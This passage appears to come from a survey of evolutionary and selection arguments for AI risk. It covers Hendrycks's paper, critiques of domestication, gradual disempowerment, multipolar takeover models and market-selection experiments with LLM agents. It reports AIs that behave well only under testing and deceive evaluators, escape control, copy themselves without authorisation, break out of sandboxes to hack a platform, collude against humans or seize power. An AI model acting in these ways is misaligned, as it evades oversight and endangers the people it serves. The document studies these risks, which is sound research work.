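Four months after DeepMind's review, Hendrycks published a paper that based its case for AI risk on evolution. He works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and wrote the paper for a wide audience instead of the AI researchers he usually addresses. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken people's efforts to choose safe systems, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build AIs that help people, but he expects others to build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the helpful ones.

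In Hendrycks's main story, companies give AI agents open-ended goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less careful company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may seldom break the law, but it spreads because having more options than its rivals lets it do slightly better. Supervisors who have gone months without correcting anything stop checking. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and the original makers' intentions have little influence.

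### How AI systems meet the conditions

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because users want different things from them and because several models together are usually more accurate than one. An army and an advertising agency, for example, would adapt the same model in different ways. Traits also persist from one version to the next because developers copy models, imitate successful ones, and reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch.

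The remaining condition is that some AIs succeed more than others. People keep AIs that are useful or only seem useful. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to keep the second, whether or not it is better.

Hendrycks thinks selection could work very fast, because many AI generations could fit into a few minutes and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Copying can be that fast, but selection by a market may be slower. If customers need months to find out which version serves them better, they have little basis for choosing among versions released every minute.

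For a formal basis, Hendrycks turns to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. He doesn't write it out, but its usual form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and a bar or E means an average. The first term on the right is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how the trait changes between an agent and its copies.

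Suppose half of all agents will break the law when they can get away with it, and that these agents leave an average of 1.1 copies each while the others leave 1.0. The first term alone raises the lawbreakers' share from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If developers also retrain the new copies, and this removes the tendency from 5% of the lawbreakers, the second term outweighs the first and the share falls to 49.8%.

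The Price equation holds for any population, so it can't show which traits will spread. Hendrycks writes that selection is "assured given basic conditions" and that only its intensity remains in question. But his conclusion also depends on which traits selection favours, which is still an open question.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has a motive. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs leave more offspring, though they don't intend to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless behaves selfishly in this sense, even if it has no idea what a person is. An AI also behaves selfishly if it helps build more capable successors that people find harder to understand.

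Under this definition, the claim that successful AIs will be selfish is easier to defend but less alarming. The tractors that replaced horses, for example, would count as selfish towards horses. To argue that competition could lead to catastrophe, Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that it favours AIs that deceive people, seek power and evade control.

Hendrycks draws part of his evidence from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules of the game alone. Language models picked up abilities that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, developers gave up some understanding and control in exchange for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can erode safety, but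 none of these systems spread by deceiving anyone.

Hendrycks also explains why testing might fail to remove deceptive systems. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests, so the tests rewarded the ability to pass them rather than low emissions on the road. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people behave well when they might get caught. An AI that can recognise a test could also behave well only while being tested. Christiano had given much the same warning about safety tests in 2019.

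Hendrycks goes further in a passage on "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, he expects those that value fitness above everything else to outcompete the rest, until nobody values beauty, pleasure or love. Bostrom feared something similar in 2004. Hendrycks doesn't answer Christiano's 2013 argument that agents who plan well compete equally hard whatever their final goals.

### Why human altruism may not carry over

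Hendrycks considers whether evolution might produce AIs that help humans, since animals and people often help one another. He finds that most of the usual explanations of altruism would lead AIs to help other AIs.

Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and once AIs can do everything better than humans, we may have as little to offer them as ravens have to offer us. This argument doesn't refute Hanson's hope that humans would keep their property, because he based it on shared laws rather than on humans being useful. Those laws would fail to protect humans if AIs could build separate institutions.

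Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that has not led humans to treat cows well. Selection between groups can also produce altruism, but a group of AIs would gain by including humans only if humans made it more effective. Even then, loyalty within a group often comes with hostility to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

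Hendrycks points out that greater intelligence could protect people by making AIs more moral only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that set out to maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy. If each assumption had an independent 70% chance of being true, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all three were true.

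### Remedies

Hendrycks doesn't expect any single safeguard to be enough, so he recommends several with different weaknesses. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions even when nobody is watching. They could also use AI to inspect the inner workings of other AIs.

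These measures apply to one system at a time, and Hendrycks argues, as Critch had, that good systems can still produce bad results together. For example, he suggests that military leaders might rationally accept an estimated 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they were certain to lose the war without them.

To deal with such problems, Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AIs and humans that would stop any single AI from seizing power. It would work only if no AI were stronger than the rest combined, and its AI members might collude against humans. An alliance that reliably prevented both dangers would be close to a singleton. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades. He calls for international cooperation to "extinguish competitive pressures", the aim Bostrom had assigned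 to a singleton.

### What he inherited and what he added

The table puts the same five questions to Hendrycks and to the two earliest texts. It adds a row on how people lose.

| | Hanson (1994) | Bostrom (2004) | Hendrycks (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Emulations' willingness to work for little, and how well they invest | The structure and values of minds; the policies of states | AI agents' goals, abilities and constraints |
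| What do competitors copy? | Whole adult minds | Minds, and modules of minds | Models, designs, data and behaviour |
| What selects? | Employers and lenders | Markets, and rivalry between states | Companies and armed forces, later AIs that design AIs |
| How fast? | As fast as factories can make hardware | Populations might double in days | Eventually, many generations in minutes |
| How do people lose? | Wages collapse, though owners of property get richer | Consciousness and enjoyment disappear, or their share dwindles | AIs escape control and displace humans |
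| What remedy? | Savings, and a tax if necessary | A singleton that changes what succeeds | Safety research, regulation and international cooperation |

Hendrycks shares the central premise of the selection argument with both earlier writers. Like Bostrom, he also thinks that a few fast-growing agents can undo the good choices of everyone else. In Hendrycks's argument, companies drop safeguards to keep up with rivals, as states in Bostrom's argument would drop a costly tax.

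An AI, unlike an emulation, may start without human values. This makes a bad outcome easier to imagine but harder to attribute to selection alone, because the AI's values might have been bad before any competition began.

Deception plays little part in Hanson's or Bostrom's text. Hanson's emulations win by openly offering to work for less, and employers know what they are getting. In Hendrycks's account, AIs can spread because the people choosing them are mistaken about them. This premise is new relative to Hanson and Bostrom, though Christiano had already used it. Evolutionary theory also let Hendrycks examine the possible sources of altruism far more systematically than Hanson and Bostrom had.

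Hendrycks cites little of this earlier work. Two of his 87 references are by Bostrom. He cites a 2003 paper in arguing that a delay in colonising space would lose little, and *Superintelligence* for the example of an AI that maximises paperclips, though the same book contains a chapter on multipolar outcomes. He does not cite Bostrom's 2004 essay or anything by Hanson, Christiano, Critch or Krueger. In an appendix, he contrasts the evolutionary view with earlier accounts of AI risk, which he describes as concerned with one badly trained AI inside a leading laboratory. He therefore presents attention to many agents and their combined effects as a departure from earlier work, although Critch and Krueger had written a long report on the subject three years before.

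Without these references, Hendrycks's readers had no easy way to find the earlier versions of the argument. Their absence doesn't prove that he hadn't read these authors, especially in a paper for general readers. Some people came across the argument through *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a broader survey that appeared three months later and drew heavily on his paper for its section on evolution.

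### Are AIs more like wolves or dogs?

The most developed reply came from the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024). In *The Selfish Machine?* they accept that AI development meets the three conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, but people bred many kinds for meekness and obedience, and often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. In the Price equation, this makes the covariance between aggression and number of offspring negative.

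On this view, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AIs are fully domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to build, release and discard. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by selection partway through his argument. They say he shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then predicts traits typical of blind selection in the wild.

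They add that AI development differs from typical evolution in other ways. Companies borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step because they partly understand what a change will do.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in his appendix. He argued that people who seem to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so market competition effectively determines the choice. He saw little point in calling it artificial selection when a developer selects an AI for being more competitive. He also thought it might be too late to remove bad traits once people depended on the AIs that had them.

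Boudry and Friederich answer that a market can select for safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers fear crashes and governments set strict rules. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Hendrycks cites the 95% fall in deaths on American commercial flights over twenty years as an argument for regulating AI. Both sides accept that competition can produce safe technology under the right rules, but they disagree about whether buyers and regulators will reward safety in AI.

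Boudry and Friederich concede that this is harder with AI, which has far more uses than a reactor and whose engineers understand much less about how it works. The difference in how visible failures are seems to matter more. Buyers can select against a fault only if they eventually notice it, and unlike a plane crash, successful deception by an AI leaves no obvious evidence.

An AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. Christiano's account offers a possible explanation, which is that training itself might produce influence-seeking and testing might then fail to remove it. The danger would then be real, but it would begin in training rather than in the competition among finished AIs that Hendrycks emphasises.

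They also doubt that superintelligent AIs would evolve blindly when they could plan their own evolution. This underestimates competition, because an AI that carefully designed its successors could still have to match its rivals' designs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could be dangerous, since an army could breed one for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would become very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources.

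### The dispute in 2026

Müller and colleagues drew a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but thought the comparison with animals was too comforting. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises one of their reasons. Breeders selected animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, while developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may erode control.

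Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code and use other computers, so greater ability gives the agent more ways to get around restrictions.

Müller and colleagues also objected that nobody controls the breeding centrally. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can modify and copy it. Boudry replied that thousands of independent farmers bred medieval crops, and that people with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, not one selfish kind. That works if their tastes differ, but if most users choose whatever earns the most money, their independent choices may select for the same traits.

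Some AI systems already evolve in a fairly literal sense. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues saw this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants. He contrasted the system with Tierra, an older simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them.

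As evidence that domestication is working, Boudry cited the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests. Competition to release models gives companies a reason to improve their alignment tools. The trend is encouraging but not conclusive on its own, because scores would also rise if models were learning to recognise tests.

In their published reply, Müller and colleagues reported that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting in experiments by Pan and colleagues (2025), and had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies in experiments by Air and colleagues (2026). Müller and colleagues accepted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that such abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. This evidence weakens the claim that people will always control AI reproduction, though a copy made in an experiment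 is still far from a population that sustains itself.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that language models only appear to deceive, because nothing about a model's future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that laboratories retrain models that deceive and select against them in later releases. If detection reduces a trait's chance of surviving into the next model, avoiding detection must improve that chance. One reader of the later essay cited a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, but to count as feral in Boudry's sense, such agents would also have to keep reproducing outside human control.

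Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them. Like Müller and colleagues, he thinks efforts to destroy them would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess a model's abilities and also the capacity of the whole system around it to evolve.

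### Would many AIs be safer than one?

Hendrycks thought it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, defend a stronger version of this claim in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. They suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. Humanity then has a 10% chance of a good outcome if one AI defeats all the others. If many survive, about 10% of them will share human values, and even a minority can protect its interests by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main exception is a long war among the AIs, which might kill humans as bystanders.

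The example assumes that the AIs' values are independent of one another. If every developer uses similar training methods, a 10% chance might mean that either all the AIs share human values or none do, and having more of them would not help.

The argument also assumes that the friendly 10% keep their share, whereas under a selection argument that share would shrink. If looking after humans slowed their growth by five percentage points a year, their share would fall below 1% within fifty years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein may be right that a multipolar world is safer at first, and Hendrycks may be right about where it leads. Which matters more depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage protecting people is for an AI, which is also what Christiano and Critch disagreed about.

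Most of the draft is about whether several AIs would survive at all. In its basic model, a single AI wins if it can attack before the next one has a defence ready:

attack time < lag + defence time

Lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, it is safe from day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. An attack that takes 6 days comes before the defence is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will often be faster than defences, partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. They consider the multipolar outcome safer, but their argument gives them some reason to expect a single AI to win instead. If a single AI did win in this way, the competition among AIs that Hendrycks describes would end before selection had much time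 to work.

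## Gradual disempowerment and related papers, 2023 to 2026

Critch and Krueger were still working on multipolar failures when Hendrycks made his argument from evolution. Critch published the Production Web again three months after Hendrycks's paper. Krueger later co-wrote the best-known account of how people might lose control of the future without any AI seizing power.

### The Production Web in a taxonomy of risks

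Critch's new co-author was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted the ways AI could harm a whole society by who would be responsible. The first question in their decision tree is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, created the technology. If not, they call the risk "diffusion of responsibility", and they give the 2010 flash crash as a real example. Further questions distinguish accidents, indifference and deliberate attacks.

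A risk of this type need not involve selection. In one of the paper's stories, employers use an algorithm that predicts whether an applicant will be arrested. People who resemble past convicts can't find work, so more of them steal, the police arrest more of them, and those arrests reinforce the algorithm's predictions. The harm comes from this feedback loop, and nothing in the story spreads by outcompeting a rival.

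The Production Web does involve selection, because automated companies undercut those that keep their human workers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies roughly maximised production. In Critch and Russell's later version, they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Critch and Russell also made the ending less certain. People may manage to shut the companies down but suffer decades of hardship and perhaps famine, they may fight the companies, or they may die out before they can organise a defence.

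Christiano had asked why a company would want production for its own sake. The new goals are more plausible, but they don't fully answer him. Human executives are accountable to shareholders and need clean air, so software that imitated them well would have reasons to stop before it ruined the atmosphere. Critch and Russell put more weight on dependence. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree, and people who relied on AI for food might find it equally hard to do without it. Their main proposed remedy was regulation modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

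### From a research group in Prague to the 2025 paper

In June 2022 Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. They wanted to study alignment wherever two systems with different goals interact, such as a company and its employees or a state and its AI, because they expected a failure in one place to cause problems in others. One of their projects concerned an "ecosystem" of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over.

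The announcement acknowledges the sources of these ideas. It lists Critch and Krueger's research on many users with many systems among the work closest to the group's own, and compares "molochs", patterns that emerge in a large system and start to pursue their own goals, with Christiano's influence-seeking patterns. A reader replied that the "reigning orthodoxy" was quite different, and that the relationship between developers and a single AI was vastly harder and more lethal to get wrong than any other.

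Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Krueger was one of the six authors, as was Nora Ammann, whom Kulveit's group had thanked in its announcement. The authorship therefore connects the paper firmly to the earlier work on multipolar failures. The references connect it less firmly, since they omit Hanson's 1994 paper, Bostrom's 2004 essay and Critch's 2021 post. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their idea with the abrupt takeovers that writers on AI safety usually discuss, but that contrast doesn't distinguish it from Bostrom's outsourcers or the Production Web.

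*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, treats the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper as an expansion of Christiano's earlier prediction that humanity might go out "with a whimper". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper", and wrote that he had been trying to say a version of this for a while with little success. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the argument for a more technical audience, *Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025).

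### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. This dependence is easy to overlook as a source of alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

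Firms pay people because they need their labour, and they produce what people spend their money on. If AI does the work, human spending determines a smaller share of production. Suppose people buy 70% of output. If output then grows tenfold while human spending only doubles, they buy 14%. They can buy twice as much as before, but firms have much less reason to care what they want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government that ignores them risks strikes, desertion and lost revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil as a partial precedent, because rulers who don't depend on their citizens' work have less reason to answer to them. AI could supply income, policing and administration all at once.

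Culture has depended on people to make it and pass it on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it normally dies out. But if AI systems write most of the stories, arguments and jokes, and exchange many of them with one another, a set of ideas could spread despite being bad for people.

Trouble in one of these areas can spread to the others. Companies that earn most of their money from automation can pay for lobbying, governments that rely on those companies may relax the rules, and popular ideas may come to justify both. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be close to irreversible, because people would need economic or political power to regain what they had lost. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even food and shelter.

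### Selection in culture, incentives elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues rely openly on selection only in their account of culture. Ideas vary, people and machines copy them, and some spread faster than others. AI changes which ideas can survive, because their carriers no longer have to stay healthy and productive. This selection acts on ideas, so the AI systems that carry them could all be copies of one model.

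"Gradual Disempowerment" explains changes in the economy and the state mostly through incentives. A firm replaces a worker because a machine is cheaper, and a ruler neglects citizens because their anger is less of a threat than it used to be. Competition strengthens these incentives and may eliminate the firms and states that resist them, but the incentives would exist without it. A world government with no rivals could also neglect people whose work it no longer needed.

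"Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, differs from Bostrom's argument, in which a singleton can protect human values because it has no competitor. If institutions serve people only while they need people, removing the competition may not help. Critch and Krueger had already suggested in 2020 that people might end up with nothing to trade for their survival, and recommended keeping them economically relevant. "Gradual Disempowerment" extended the point to politics and culture.

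The five questions have looser answers for "Gradual Disempowerment" than for any earlier text. Firms and states vary in how much they rely on people, and the ideas in circulation also vary. Competitors copy business methods, policies and cultural products. Selection comes from markets, rivalry between states, and audiences that may include machines. The paper gives no growth rates, so readers can't use it to calculate how long the process would take. Its proposed remedies include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much wealth and authority AI systems can accumulate, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to align a whole society instead of a single machine.

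### Would people with honest advisers stop it?

Tom Davidson, who had co-written the 2020 review of agency rents, wrote the fullest critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepted that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and that this limit would disappear. But he thought the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control of everyone else. He guessed that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power was about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

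His main reason is that, if alignment is solved, the few dozen people who lead the most important states and AI companies can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant where things are heading. They will learn that they are about to lose power, and since they want to keep it, they will slow down or strike a deal. Davidson expected a deal to be fairly easy, with so few people involved and AI to help them negotiate.

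Kulveit objected that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves the institution, and that a government's AI would be aligned with the government rather than with its leader. He pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer sets them or decides how to spend them. He argued that if the AI did obey the leader personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

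Another reader objected to the royal comparison. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed after defying their assemblies, and later monarchs yielded peacefully with those examples in mind. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual loss of influence. Kulveit's dilemma still holds despite this objection, but if the AI obeys the leader, one person keeps a great deal of power, which is the outcome Davidson had predicted.

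One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that leaders might understand the danger and accept it anyway. Someone could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who refused such bargains might be too weak in the meantime to affect the outcome. Even if all the leaders wanted a deal, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

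This answer is better than the one about kings, because an honest adviser doesn't remove either problem. Other readers added that an assistant that does what people want will also withhold bad news they don't want to hear, and that decades of scientific agreement on climate change have produced too little action. But losing power permanently threatens a head of state far more personally than a warmer climate does, so Davidson's leaders would have a stronger motive to act.

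### Who would own the machines?

Davidson also found the economic part of the argument unconvincing. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, copying the systems would push wages down towards the cost of hardware, as Hanson had argued, and governments could tax whatever was left. People could also have AI invest their savings, so they needn't fall behind as investors.

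Kulveit answered that both property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely more on the state just as it was losing its reason to care about them. Another defender of the paper said this dependence would be new, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on savings can lose everything in a single theft. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. (Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.) A critic replied that such limits on investing would hold back AI systems at least as much as people, so they would help well-connected humans rather than machines.

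A separate exchange about the paper concerned how much of a disadvantage it is for a group to keep people in charge. The example was two teams of people and AI, both of which tell their AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B adds the condition that its people must remain in control. A defender of the paper expected team A to win and its people to lose control. A critic replied, much as Christiano had to Critch, that team B's AI could compete just as hard as team A's.

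The critic also considered a case in which alignment is still unsolved. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and spends one month on safety work that succeeds half the time. B finishes first in a third of cases and has aligned AI in half of those. It therefore has a one in six chance of finishing first with aligned AI, compared with an even chance of finishing first had it not delayed. The critic regarded this as a one-time disadvantage for B, while the defender expected such disadvantages to continue.

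A one-time loss and slower growth have very different effects under selection. If B starts out equal to A and loses half its resources once, it holds a third of the total from then on. If B instead grows one percentage point a year more slowly than A, its share falls to a third after 69 years and to less than 5% after 300.

The readers also disagreed about the cost of supporting people. One put the cost of feeding everybody at about 1% of world output. Another objected that maintaining everyone's current level of comfort would take roughly 100% of today's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the same support would take only 1% of output, so the burden would be heavy mainly in the early years. Critch had also thought that human values would be most vulnerable in those years.

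Davidson's argument gives good grounds to doubt that every human would lose power. But capital protects only the people who own it, and he expected most people to lose power.

### Culture, and the missing story

Davidson made his own selection argument about culture. He suggested that people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who flourish. He added that people with money would decide which cultural products sell. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. Another reader thought that groups on humanity's side could compete even if they paid for only 1% of AI content, as long as a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can get. All of this assumes that people can recognise what harms them before the harm is widespread.

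Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state should make one another worse. All three serve people reasonably well now, so mutual reinforcement might just as easily keep them that way. The paper's argument therefore needs something that first makes them serve people less well. Davidson accepted that competition to hand decisions to misaligned AI could do this, but thought such competition was a clearer description of the danger than an interplay between three systems. Others asked for a concrete account of, for example, how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician could win an election by promising to stop the process.

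Davidson tried to write such a scenario himself. In it, about twenty AI developers compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for particular customers. People choose assistants that flatter them, and truthful ones embarrass the companies that sell them, so eventually nobody offers truthful AI on sensitive subjects. People who worry about the future start fewer AI companies, or adopt beliefs that make their work feel acceptable. A careful minority keeps its wealth but controls less than 1% of the total. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely, since employees would want truthful models for their own use. His version relies on selection more than the original does, using it to explain how honest advisers might disappear.

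*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress needs chip factories, power stations and steady investment, which a declining society might fail to maintain. The criticism applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh, who expects weakened institutions to collapse, than to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an economy that can keep growing without people.

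### When advice changes the person who takes it

Even a system that can only talk may reduce a person's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a share ε of a person's behaviour follows an AI's advice and the rest follows their own habits. Taking advice now increases ε later. The paper defines a person's power as what they could guarantee whatever the AI told them, so any influence that passes to the AI counts as lost control.

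For example, suppose ε starts at 10% and each exchange closes a twentieth of the remaining gap to 100%. After twelve exchanges, the advice directs more than half of what the person does. The model subtracts a credit from the loss if the adviser is benevolent, so losing control needn't make the person worse off. Davidson had similarly argued that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be wise. But doing so would make people depend on the AI staying aligned, since they would become less and less able to manage without it.

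*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Someone who follows a good doctor's advice defers without losing anything important. Disempowerment begins when people misjudge reality or their own values, or act against those values. The study treats this as less permanent and less widespread than the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent machines. Selection would then act first among people, favoring those who use AI well.

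### Mathematical models of selection among AI agents

Most of the arguments so far have been verbal. Researchers have also modelled selection among AI agents mathematically and tested it in experiments.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a finished model as the organism that competes. Fine-tuning it, or training a new model on its outputs, counts as reproduction, and changes to its design or data count as mutation. Fitness is performance across a set of benchmark tasks. Training a single model is like the growth of an embryo, and selection happens only among finished models and their descendants. This definition excludes the process that worried Christiano most, in which training itself selects for influence-seeking. It also assumes that the tasks people set stay roughly the same over the period in question, which is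 doubtful when AI products change so quickly.

Other researchers measure how well different agents do against one another and then calculate which would spread. They use the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, and the table A lists what each type earns against each type. The first term in the brackets is type i's average earnings in the current population, and the second is the average for everyone. A type's share grows when it earns more than average. The equation works like the simple model of two growing types, except that the advantage s now depends on the current mix of types.

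*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies this to agents built on the language model Kimi K2, in games where each player submits a program that the other can read. The population starts split equally between agents instructed to cooperate, agents instructed to deceive and agents instructed only to maximise their payoff. In one game, the payoff maximisers take over the population from almost any starting mixture.

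*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The agents have neutral, deceptive or benevolent personas, and the table gives their average payoff per round:

| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
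| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

In an equal mixture, the benevolent agents earn 1.97 on average, the neutral ones 1.91 and the deceptive ones 1.59, so deception dies out. When the agents can communicate, the benevolent persona has the only basin of attraction, with a share of 70%. But its advantage over the neutral persona in a mostly neutral population is just 0.01 a round, which chance could easily reverse.

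These results contradict the idea that competition always rewards deception, but they don't show that it rarely does. Agents in a repeated game can punish a cheat in the next round, whereas Hendrycks was worried about deception that nobody notices.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models selection through users' choices. Its 512 simulated users run AI assistants with little supervision and tend to copy the choices of users who do well. Each user chooses a language model and an attitude for it, and the assistants play in groups of 4 or 64. Each choice has a 0.25% chance of changing at random per generation, an average of between two and three changes across the population. Successful choices spread, but the population never becomes uniform and keeps fluctuating around a typical mix. This resembles Alchian's economy, where imitation takes the place of heredity.

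### An experiment with bankrupt agents

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues reported an experiment in which agents went out of business and others replaced them (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*). Each run had twenty agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. For 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

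Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token, or piece of text, it produced. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the experimenters replaced it with a new one. The new agent's prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts ever learned the rules or the agents' results, so none of them could plan how to win.

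At the start, agents answered correctly 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens. At that level they lost money in both markets. An agent needed to be right at least 80% of the time to break even in the first, and had to use no more than 100 tokens in the second. After 25 rounds, the average over ten runs was:

| | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
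| Market that fines errors | 94% | 443 | 47% |
| Market that charges for tokens | 10% | 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 67% | 383 | 32% |

In the second market, agents became cheap to run but almost useless, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to do hard arithmetic, so selection for short answers also removed the correct ones. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator".

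As a check, the runs without selection removed two agents at random each round, so any trend had to come from the rewriting or from chance. In terms of the Price equation, these runs estimate how traits change between an agent and its copies, separately from differences in success. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the drift was real, selection in the token market had to overcome it, and some of the improvement in the other market was not due to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues could not confidently attribute the rise in token use in the first market to selection either.

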